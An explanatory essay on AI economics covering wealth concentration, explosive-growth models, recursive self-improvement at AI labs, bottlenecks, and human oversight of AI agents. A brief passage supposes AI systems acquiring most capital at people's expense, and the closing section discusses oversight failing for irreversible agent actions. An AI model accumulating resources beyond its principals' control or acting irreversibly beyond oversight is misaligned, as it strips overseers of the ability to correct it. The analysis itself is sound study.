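Heirs could also spend family fortunes or give them away, as they often have. Trammell and Patel reply that trusts already let people leave money to their descendants while limiting how fast they can spend it, and that AI could make those limits easier to enforce. Giving might not disperse wealth much either. US law requires foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, so a foundation that earned 30 percent could spend the minimum and still grow rapidly. In the model of Moll and colleagues, wealth at the top becomes more concentrated as capital's share rises,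 even though families regularly lose everything. More frequent losses would make capital scarcer, which would raise the return on the fortunes that survived.

New companies have been another source of turnover, because they take business from older ones and make their founders and early employees rich, including people who started with little. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because the gains would go to whoever owned those systems. They accept that AI could also help small savers pool their money and make the same investments as the rich, but doubt that this would close the gap completely.

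Capital flight is a problem for the proposed remedy, because investors can avoid a tax by putting new investment in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At a 100 percent return, this takes less than a year. Automation would also remove one reason to stay, since factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, replies that the major powers could enforce such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, by restricting capital movements and pressuring smaller countries.

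Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises implausible. If the law let AI systems own property, the systems that invested best could end up with most of the capital, and people of every class would lose their share. It is also unclear whether property law would survive such a large change. Trammell and Patel largely set these questions aside, so their argument is about how people would divide wealth if they still controlled it.

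### Saving and independence from wages

Workers' savings finance part of the investment in automation, although the argument so far assumes that automation can finance itself. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can reduce the saving that finances it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital and AI income covers all the investment that further automation needs.

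Suppose an economy produces 100, further automation requires 20 of investment, and owners save 30 percent of their income. If owners receive 40, they save 12 and workers must supply the other 8. If owners receive 70, they save 21 and automation no longer depends on workers' savings. Even if output fell to 97 and owners still received 70 percent of it, they would save just over 20, still enough to fund the automation. Edhan and Hellman similarly find that automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway while lowering its output, if enough income moves to owners. After breakaway, wages can fall or rise depending on how easily AI replaces people.

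Edhan and Hellman describe a whole economy, but a household can also reach a point where it no longer needs wages. Suppose a household starts with nothing, earns a constant wage, saves a fraction *s* of it and reinvests all returns. Its investment income covers its spending after *n* years, where

(1 + *r*)^*n* = 1/*s*

At a return of 6.5 percent, a household that saves a tenth of its wage needs about 37 years to build up enough capital to replace that wage. At 10.3 percent, the return in the extreme scenario when capital is slow to expand, it needs between 23 and 24 years. Higher returns therefore help people who can save, provided that they keep their jobs long enough. Someone who loses their job after five years gains little from them, and a household that needs its whole wage for rent and food never reaches the goal at any return.

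### Inequality between countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers whose output could rise quickly with imported equipment and methods. Full automation would take away this advantage, because extra workers would add little to what machines could produce.

Suppose a rich country has 20 times as much capital per person as a poor one and both use the same technology. In a standard model of today's economy, where capital earns a third of income, output per person is only about 2.7 times as high in the rich country. More people work with each machine in the poor country, so a new machine earns more there and investors have a reason to build it there. If machines do all the work, output per person is 20 times as high in the rich country, and a new machine earns the same in both.

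A few countries, led by the United States and China, host most of the world's AI chips and data centres, but the owners may be foreign. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. The host country can earn money from energy, land and taxes, but the profits go to the firms' shareholders, wherever they live.

Natural resources would help some poor countries, though probably not enough to close the gap. These resources account for a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel also warn that the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined and become a military threat to it.

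### Whether inequality matters if everyone is richer

Incomes could remain very unequal even as every country and household became much richer. Zvi would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He cites a recent review of studies in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality is not necessarily associated with poor well-being or mental health. He also cites the economist Tom Holden, who argues that inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth. A billionaire who reinvests everything and lives modestly leaves more for others to consume than one who builds palaces.

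But growth alone would not make everyone richer, because people with no capital and no wage would have no income unless someone gave them money. Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep them all in great comfort, because total wealth would be so large.

The more serious objection is that wealth also buys power. The investor Paul Graham, whom Zvi quotes, says people reasonably fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy news media. Zvi considers this a good argument, and his own optimism depends on political stability. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital, as well as income, for the same reason. People who live on transfers are comfortable only while those in power keep paying, and they may have little influence over them once nobody needs their work.

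## How growth could accelerate

Zvi's small tax would keep everyone in comfort only if the economy were already far richer than it is today. How soon that could happen depends on whether AI raises output once or starts self-reinforcing growth. Growth could reinforce itself if machines built more machines, or if AI did the research that improves AI.

### Four patterns of faster growth

In a one-time rise, output climbs to a higher level and growth then returns to its old rate, as in Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent. Growth could also move to a higher rate and stay there. In explosive growth, the rate keeps rising, though some economists call any growth above about 30 percent a year explosive, even if the rate is constant. A mathematical singularity is an extreme form of explosive growth in which the formula for output reaches infinity on a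 particular date.

The four economies in this table all start with an output of 100.

| | After 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 49 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise: 19% gain over the first decade, on top of 2% growth | 145 | 178 | 265 | 317 |
| Higher rate: 5% growth every year | 165 | 272 | 739 | 1,159 |
| Explosive: growth starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 points a year | 128 | 182 | 495 | 885 |
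| Singularity: growth starts at 2% and rises in proportion to output | 125 | 167 | 500 | 5,000 |

The last economy's output becomes infinite in year 50, but for the first 40 years it looks much like the one above it. After ten years, both are smaller than the economy that had a one-time gain. A few years of growth figures would therefore not show which pattern an economy was following.

A single equation can produce steady growth, explosive growth or a slowdown. Let *S* be the level of a technology, such as the quality of AI software, and suppose that it improves at the speed

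d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *S*^(−*β*). If *β* is positive, growth slows as the technology improves. If *β* is negative, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Starting from *S* = 1, the solutions are:

| *β* | *S* at time *t* | Growth rate | *S* at *t* = 1 | *S* at *t* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | Falls | 2.25 | 3.8 |
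| 0 | e^*t* | Constant | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| −0.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² | Rises | 4 | 400 |

With *β* = −0.5, *S* reaches infinity at *t* = 2. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, so each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by this ratio, infinitely many of them add up to exactly 2.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. If a model's equation has a singularity, it must stop being accurate before that date, because something it leaves out, such as the supply of energy, starts to limit output. Improvements in software have a limit too, since every task needs some computation. The practical effect depends on how far the acceleration gets before it meets a limit. In the example, *S* is 100 times its starting value at *t* = 1.8 and 10,000 times at *t* = 1.98. Even if a limit stopped progress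 at 100 times the starting value, the change would be enormous.

### Machines that build machines

In Trammell and Korinek's equation for perfect substitution, *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, each machine can build *A* new ones a year. Suppose that machines already produce nearly everything, that investors put a fraction *s* of output into new machines, and that a fraction *d* of the existing ones wear out each year. Then

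growth in the number of machines = *s* × *A* − *d*

If *s* is 40 percent and *d* is 5 percent, a stock of machines that take four years to copy themselves (*A* = 0.25) grows 5 percent a year. If they take one year (*A* = 1), the stock grows 35 percent a year. That growth rate would fall to 10 percent if the machines lost value at 30 percent a year, as Albrecht's AI chips do.

These rates are high but constant. Building more machines of the same quality raises growth above today's rate, but growth accelerates further only if *A* rises. If *A* starts at 0.25 and improves by 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years, and growth rises from 5 to 15 percent. Growth would then keep rising without limit, although output would remain finite at every date.

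People might save less as they get richer, which would slow the construction of machines. Trammell and Korinek examine this possibility with the standard theory of saving, in which households postpone spending if the return is high enough. They find that as *A* rises, the return rises too, and spending still grows at an ever faster rate. The acceleration would stop only if people's unwillingness to postpone spending increased without limit as they got richer.

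### Ideas get harder to find

The second loop concerns the source of improvements in technology. Today they come mostly from people, and each tends to take more effort than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

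Growth economists describe this with a formula much like the one above:

growth rate of technology = research input / (level of technology)^*β*

The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. The table shows the values that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses in its calibration for three fields, and what each value implies.

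| Field | *β* | Research needed to keep growth constant after the technology doubles | Eventual gain from 1% more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 5% |
| AI software | 1 | 2 times as much | 1% |
| All other technology | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | 0.3% |

The value for hardware fits the history of chips. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times. If each doubling requires 15 percent more research than the last, the research required grows about 18-fold over 21 doublings. Chip research got harder, but much more slowly than chips improved.

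As long as people do the research, technology can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing. With a *β* of 3.1, effort has to grow 3.1 percent a year for technology to grow 1 percent a year. Automating research lets effort grow without more people, because better technology then supplies more automated researchers.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues connect several kinds of research in one model and ask when the improvements would keep getting faster. In the model, the amount of work AI can do, or AI labour, depends on how good its software is, how much computing a dollar of hardware provides, and how much money is spent on hardware. A 1 percent increase in any of these gives 1 percent more AI labour.

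Suppose AI labour increases by 1 percent and AI does a fraction *f* of software research. Software research then increases by *f* percent, and software eventually improves by *f*/*β* percent. Better software means more AI labour, which starts another round. Each round can be larger or smaller than the one before, just as an epidemic grows or shrinks depending on how many people each patient infects.

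A simplified version of the condition adds up all the ways in which AI labour leads to more AI labour. Growth becomes explosive if

*fS*/*βS* + *fH*/*βH* + *fA*/((1 − *α*) × *βA*) + *fY* > 1

The first two terms cover research on software and hardware. The third covers research on all other technology, which makes the economy richer and so adds to AI labour by providing more money for chips. *α* is the share of income that capital earns today, about one third, and dividing by 1 − *α* allows for the extra investment that higher output pays for. In the last term, AI takes over a share *fY* of the work people now do to produce goods and services, and the output from that work also pays for more chips.

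With the values of *β* in the table, the sum is *fS* + 5*fH* + 0.48*fA* + *fY*. Growth would start to explode at the level of automation where this sum equals 1.

| Where AI takes over the same share *f* of the work | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, including production | 7.5*f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6*f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software research only | *f* | 100%, exactly on the boundary |
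| Production only | *f* | 100%, exactly on the boundary |
| Other research only | 0.48*f* | None |

Automation still helps below the threshold of 1. If AI did 10 percent of software and hardware research, the total would be 0.6. An initial gain of 1 percent in AI labour would lead to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, adding up to 2.5 percent. At a total of 1, each gain would be as large as the one before.

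The last two rows of the table match Trammell and Korinek's results. Automating all production but no research produces their economy of self-copying machines, which grows at a high but constant rate. Automating all research outside computing is not enough to make growth accelerate, because ideas in those fields get harder to find too quickly.

Software's position on the boundary matters because it is the field that AI companies are closest to automating. If AI did all software research while hardware and spending stayed fixed, software would improve at a constant rate. If companies also kept buying more and better chips, that rate would rise. The result also depends on *βS*, which nobody knows precisely enough to rule out either 0.8 or 1.2. At 0.8, fully automated software research would be explosive on its own, while at 1.2 it would slow down unless something else improved too.

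One objection to the low threshold for hardware is that engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and progress in chips has not exploded. Computers may have done well under 20 percent of the research as the model defines it, since the model counts only work in which more computing leads directly to more research. Alternatively, the threshold of 0.2 may be too low. Bloom and co-authors did not adjust research effort for improvements in researchers' tools, so part of the progress they attribute to people may have come from better computers. Without that help, the difficulty of improving chips would have risen faster, and the threshold would be higher.

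The condition also assumes that the effects of different tasks on research multiply together. If tasks are stronger complements than that, the ones that still need people could hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

### A singularity within six years

Crossing the threshold does not mean that growth would be fast. In the simple equation, the time to a singularity is

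years to a singularity = 1 / (*g* × *x*)

where *g* is the starting growth rate and *x* is how far *β* is below zero. With an *x* of 0.1, a technology that starts at 2 percent a year needs 500 years. One that starts at 100 percent a year needs 10. Explosive growth is a more immediate possibility in AI than in the rest of the economy mainly because AI is already improving so quickly.

Davidson and colleagues therefore simulate a simple version of their model that matches recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5 percent matters because automating software research alone brings the total in the condition to 1, while also automating 5 percent of hardware research, other research and production brings it to 1.32. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.32 increase.

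The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the simulation does not predict a date. Full automation is a demanding assumption, because AI would have to choose research questions, design experiments and interpret results as well as write code. The simulation also extrapolates trends in AI progress far beyond the observed range. It does show that growth could accelerate without AI automating much of the physical economy, provided that AI had fully automated software research.

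### Why another model finds almost no effect

Korinek and colleagues reach a very different result for 2030, even though Korinek worked on both papers. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher at the start of 2030 than it would be without AI.

In the model, research spending is a share of GDP that does not depend on AI. AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030, so it raises research spending by 32 percent too. This increases the growth rate of the stock of ideas only from 1.67 percent a year to about 2.2 percent, and most of the increase in spending comes in the last two years. If research spending stayed that much higher forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher, but most of this gain would take decades.

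The model of Korinek and colleagues has a single stock of ideas, and new ideas get harder to find almost as quickly as they do for "all other technology" in the model of Davidson and colleagues. It does not separate out software or hardware research, where feedback is strongest. New ideas also do not help AI to automate more tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead assume a path for how much AI improves at each task, and they treat any gains from AI improving itself as already included in that path. They call their estimate of the innovation effect "likely a lower bound". For these reasons, the 0.6 percent is not evidence against the research loop.

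The extreme scenario is closer to a very large one-time rise in GDP than to explosive growth. Its GDP growth of 15.4 percent comes almost entirely from AI spreading to more cognitive work, and the amount of such work is limited. Growth would fall again once that spread was complete, unless AI kept improving quickly at the tasks it had already taken over or moved into physical work.

### How much AI research AI already does

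AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they have automated. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

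The 26 percent is not a direct measure of *fS*, because work led by AI may still need people. If every project still needed a researcher's time, doubling the amount of AI labour would produce much less than the formula implies. Even if *fS* were 26 percent, with no automation anywhere else, the total would be 0.26, far below the threshold of 1. AI would then need to do about 15 percent of hardware research as well for growth to become explosive. The rise from under 1 percent in six months is more striking than the level, although a company can hand over the easiest projects first.

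AI systems have also improved quickly on tests of research skills. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to study, so a second experiment is more relevant. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

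None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure this by studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

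This is the best evidence so far that the research loop has begun to work, but outsiders can check little of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling of the pace does not establish explosive growth, since the pace could then stop rising. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be weak evidence of progress in research where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

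Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff have to work for AI to improve twice as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that this would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing from its model Mythos. If that gain was fourfold, staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, disputes the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that 5 times would be enough. If progress rises with a fixed power of staff speed, doubling that speed would make AI improve about 35 percent faster on Redwood's figure and 14 percent faster on Anthropic's. The figures differ because the two organisations hold different views of how much progress depends on researchers' work rather than on computing capacity, which faster staff do not increase.

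By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a model released in October, reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

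In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he linked the faster pace of releases to this help. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps to design models, generate training data and find errors, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

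Kavukcuoglu's remarks may reflect what changed after October, but both accounts could also be true. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of the research while progress stays on its old trend, as happened with earlier research tools. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. A chief executive also has a commercial reason to describe the company's products as improving themselves.

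*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, and an explosion in AI progress could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A more direct test would be to track how fast AI improves when the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. Companies have been adding computing so quickly that it could explain faster progress. If progress sped up without more computing or researchers, AI's own contribution would be a much more likely cause.

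## Bottlenecks that could slow the acceleration

Faster progress in AI raises total output only as far as the rest of the economy can use it. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however good the other tasks become. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986, which better engines would not have prevented.

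Jones's main example is computers, which have improved 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without making people 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Income data fit this explanation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent at the height of the dot-com boom to about 3 percent now. Firms use far more computing than they did then, but its price has fallen even faster, as one would expect if computing complements other work.

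### The arithmetic of a weak link

Suppose an economy has two tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. The standard production formula then reduces to

1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*

where *Y* is output, *X* and *Z* are the amounts of the two tasks, and *a* and *b* are constants. This resembles a journey in two stages, whose total time is the sum of the times for each stage. A task's share of income equals its share of that sum. If machines make the first task free and unlimited, *a*/*X* drops to zero and the sum shrinks by the task's income share, *s*. Output is therefore multiplied by

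1/(1 − *s*)

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. For other values of the elasticity *σ* below one, the multiple is

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| Tasks that become free | Share of income | Output multiple, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
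| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent uses an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 (the second row). At 0.5, the same technology would raise GDP by 50 percent. At one, making even a single task free would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because a review of published estimates puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. Two other studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks.

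The formula leaves every worker in their present job, so it understates the gains. If people did all the work and machines then took over half of the tasks, the displaced workers could move to the other half, which would double the number of people on each remaining task. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would then be four times its old level, instead of the doubling the formula gives.

### What automation did for past growth

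To measure how much past growth came from strengthening weak links, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task. Official productivity statistics do not record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, and to estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did moved to machines each year.

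Jones and Tonetti then compare this pace with the official figures. When machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on the remaining ones and gets more of each done. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect raises labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. Measured productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for changes in the labour share, rose by 2.3 percent a year, leaving no room for people getting better at the tasks they kept. To account for TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, and suggest that a graduate today without a computer would probably write essays or invert matrices little better than a graduate in 1950.

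They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered, while people would have kept doing everything else at nearly the same pace. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent.

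The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with one of 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. The figure depends even more on the estimates from ChatGPT. If automation was half as fast, the method shows only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. In the January version of the paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

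### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti use this history to set up a model with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it with two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical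 trend, a jump that has not yet appeared in US growth figures.

Each simulation has a version in which people always do 3 percent of the tasks. In the fast simulation, this prevents the explosion, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow simulation, it makes no visible difference for 75 years, because machines are still far from automating the last tasks.

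A single number, *Φ*, measures the strength of the feedback loop, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is approximately

*Φ* = (*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / *g*

where *h* is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity (0.5 percent), *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the economy's initial growth rate (3 percent, including population growth). The table applies this formula to other values of the elasticity and the speed of automation.

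| Elasticity between tasks | *x* = 0.85% (half the estimate) | *x* = 1.7% (private business) | *x* = 4% (computer industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

The slow simulation is just below the threshold, and an elasticity of 0.5 would put it above, so its long-run outcome is very uncertain. The full model gives it a *Φ* of 0.95, which implies that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but a *Φ* of 0.90 would imply only 9 percent. The slow start is more robust. The January version put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend instead of 13, which is still a small gain after several decades. Growth accelerates so gradually near the threshold that being above or below it makes little difference to the next generation.

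### Why critics expect faster automation

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in a newer version of the fast simulation. The main disagreement is over robots. Jones and Tonetti say some work is likely to need people for several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The remaining weak links would then no longer be human labour, so the elasticity would stop mattering.

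Bayesian Investor also objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that can learn many different jobs. This is a good reason not to treat the historical pace of automation as a limit. The 2030 date is harder to defend, because it assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, where machines have improved more slowly. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since the 2005 driverless vehicle contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

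Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that one stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. The single stock also rules out the feedback in which AI research improves AI faster than other technologies. And the model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

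Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". *Data-Driven Automation* comes close to providing a model of research aimed at bottlenecks. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms in that model put a disproportionate amount of capital into the tasks for which machines have the least data. Machines then improve at the next tasks to be automated about as fast as at those they already do, and the economy approaches full automation. The result concerns where the economy ends up, so it does not show whether getting there takes ten years or a hundred.

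### The race between automation and its bottlenecks

The weak-link formula takes the list of automated tasks as given. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines move on to further tasks fast enough. How fast that has to be follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose that machines can do a share *m* of all tasks in unlimited amounts and that all *L* workers concentrate on the rest. The most the economy can produce is then proportional to

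*L* / (1 − *m*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

If machines take over *x* percent of the remaining human tasks each year, this limit rises by *x*/(1 − *σ*) percent a year. At the historical pace of 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, it rises by 2.4 percent a year. For output to keep growing at 30 percent a year with the same elasticity, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 12 times the historical pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to take over 15 percent. Explosive growth is therefore possible despite weak links, but only if economy-wide automation becomes many times faster than it has ever been.

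*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this limit to AI research, where the pace of automation depends on research. Greater efficiency provides more automated researchers, much as population growth provides more human ones, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the work it can already do, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. To keep progress accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort must also more than double the limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, that requires cutting the human share of research tasks by more than 29 percent each time, for example from 10 percent to less than 7.1 percent. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than earlier ones, progress could slow when automation is nearly complete.

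*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research effort in three areas of AI between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means acceleration. At those values, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But the calculation starts after AI has taken over all the research and assumes no other bottleneck appears, so it does not settle whether bottlenecks would slow the acceleration.

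Slow automation is also among the more convincing objections that *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers. Even a 10,000-fold increase in world output would mean growth of only about 12 percent a year if it took 80 years, well short of the 30 percent that economists often call explosive. The paper doubts that the transition would take so long, because AI would have to need far more compute and data to do everything than to start speeding up growth. Detailed forecasts of AI progress do not usually predict such a large gap. However, those forecasts date from 2020 and 2023, and a long delay in robotics could still create one.

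### Land and energy

Even if machines did all the work, they would still need space and power. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if land's share of income stays at 5 percent, economic growth cannot exceed 20 times the rate of technical progress, so growth can still accelerate if technical progress does.

Land's share of income stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly one. If the elasticity were 0.5 and land's share were 5 percent, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only twentyfold, and growth would then stop unless technology also made land more productive. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be less than four times today's output. Natural resources have not taken a clearly rising share of income as the economy has grown, which is some evidence against such low values. But even a twentyfold limit would allow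 about 16 years of growth at 20 percent a year, so land could cut an acceleration short without preventing it.

Energy is similarly plentiful in principle. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in sunlight reaching the earth's surface, so consumption could grow about 5,000-fold before matching it. If energy use grew in step with output, this would take around 430 years at 2 percent growth but only about 32 years at 30 percent. Solar power would reach its limit sooner, because nobody could cover the whole planet in panels.

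The time it takes to build power stations and grid connections would matter much sooner. In the earlier example of self-copying machines, growth is 35 percent a year if copying takes one year. If the machines also had to build their own power supply and copying took four years, growth would be only 5 percent. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be among the main limits on growth after 2030.

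### Rules and experiments

Some bottlenecks would remain because of regulation, even if machines could do the work. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however good AI becomes at medicine. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation hosted by the research group Epoch AI, includes inputs in fixed supply but leaves out the regulation of occupations, so it could overstate how quickly growth would rise. Unlike the supply of land, though, rules can change, and the more output a rule held back, the more pressure governments would face to relax it.

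Experiments limit research in much the same way. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent on planning and analysis and two spent waiting for results. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the project would still take two months, so research would be at most five times as fast. The formula is the same as for an elasticity of 0.5, with shares of time in place of shares of income. In medicine the wait can be much longer, because observing a drug's effects after five years takes at least five years, however many AI researchers are available.

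A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, much as waiting for patients in clinical trials slows medical research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments. Adding automated researchers would therefore achieve little unless the companies also had more chips to test the researchers' ideas. Research could also run short of high-quality data, or of people with the judgement to choose promising experiments. AI with better judgement would ease the shortage of such people, and also the shortage of compute, because a project that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them.

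## Human oversight and the cost of checking capable systems

Checking AI's work can be a weak link like any other task. Suppose a person needs 50 minutes to write a report and 10 minutes to check it. Even if AI writes the reports instantly, output per person rises at most sixfold as long as the person still checks every one. A firm can get past that limit by checking less, but then nobody knows how many of its reports are wrong.

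### What oversight consists of

Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, understand it, judge it, correct it and stop it. For example, an accountant overseeing an AI agent that pays a company's invoices has to see each payment, understand what it was for, judge whether it was right, reverse it if it was wrong, and shut the agent down if the mistakes continue. Losing one of these abilities can make the others useless. An accountant who cannot recognise a fraudulent payment will not know to stop the agent, and recognising the fraud helps little once the money has gone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Close supervision is also expensive, and it removes much of the benefit of using an agent that can work alone.

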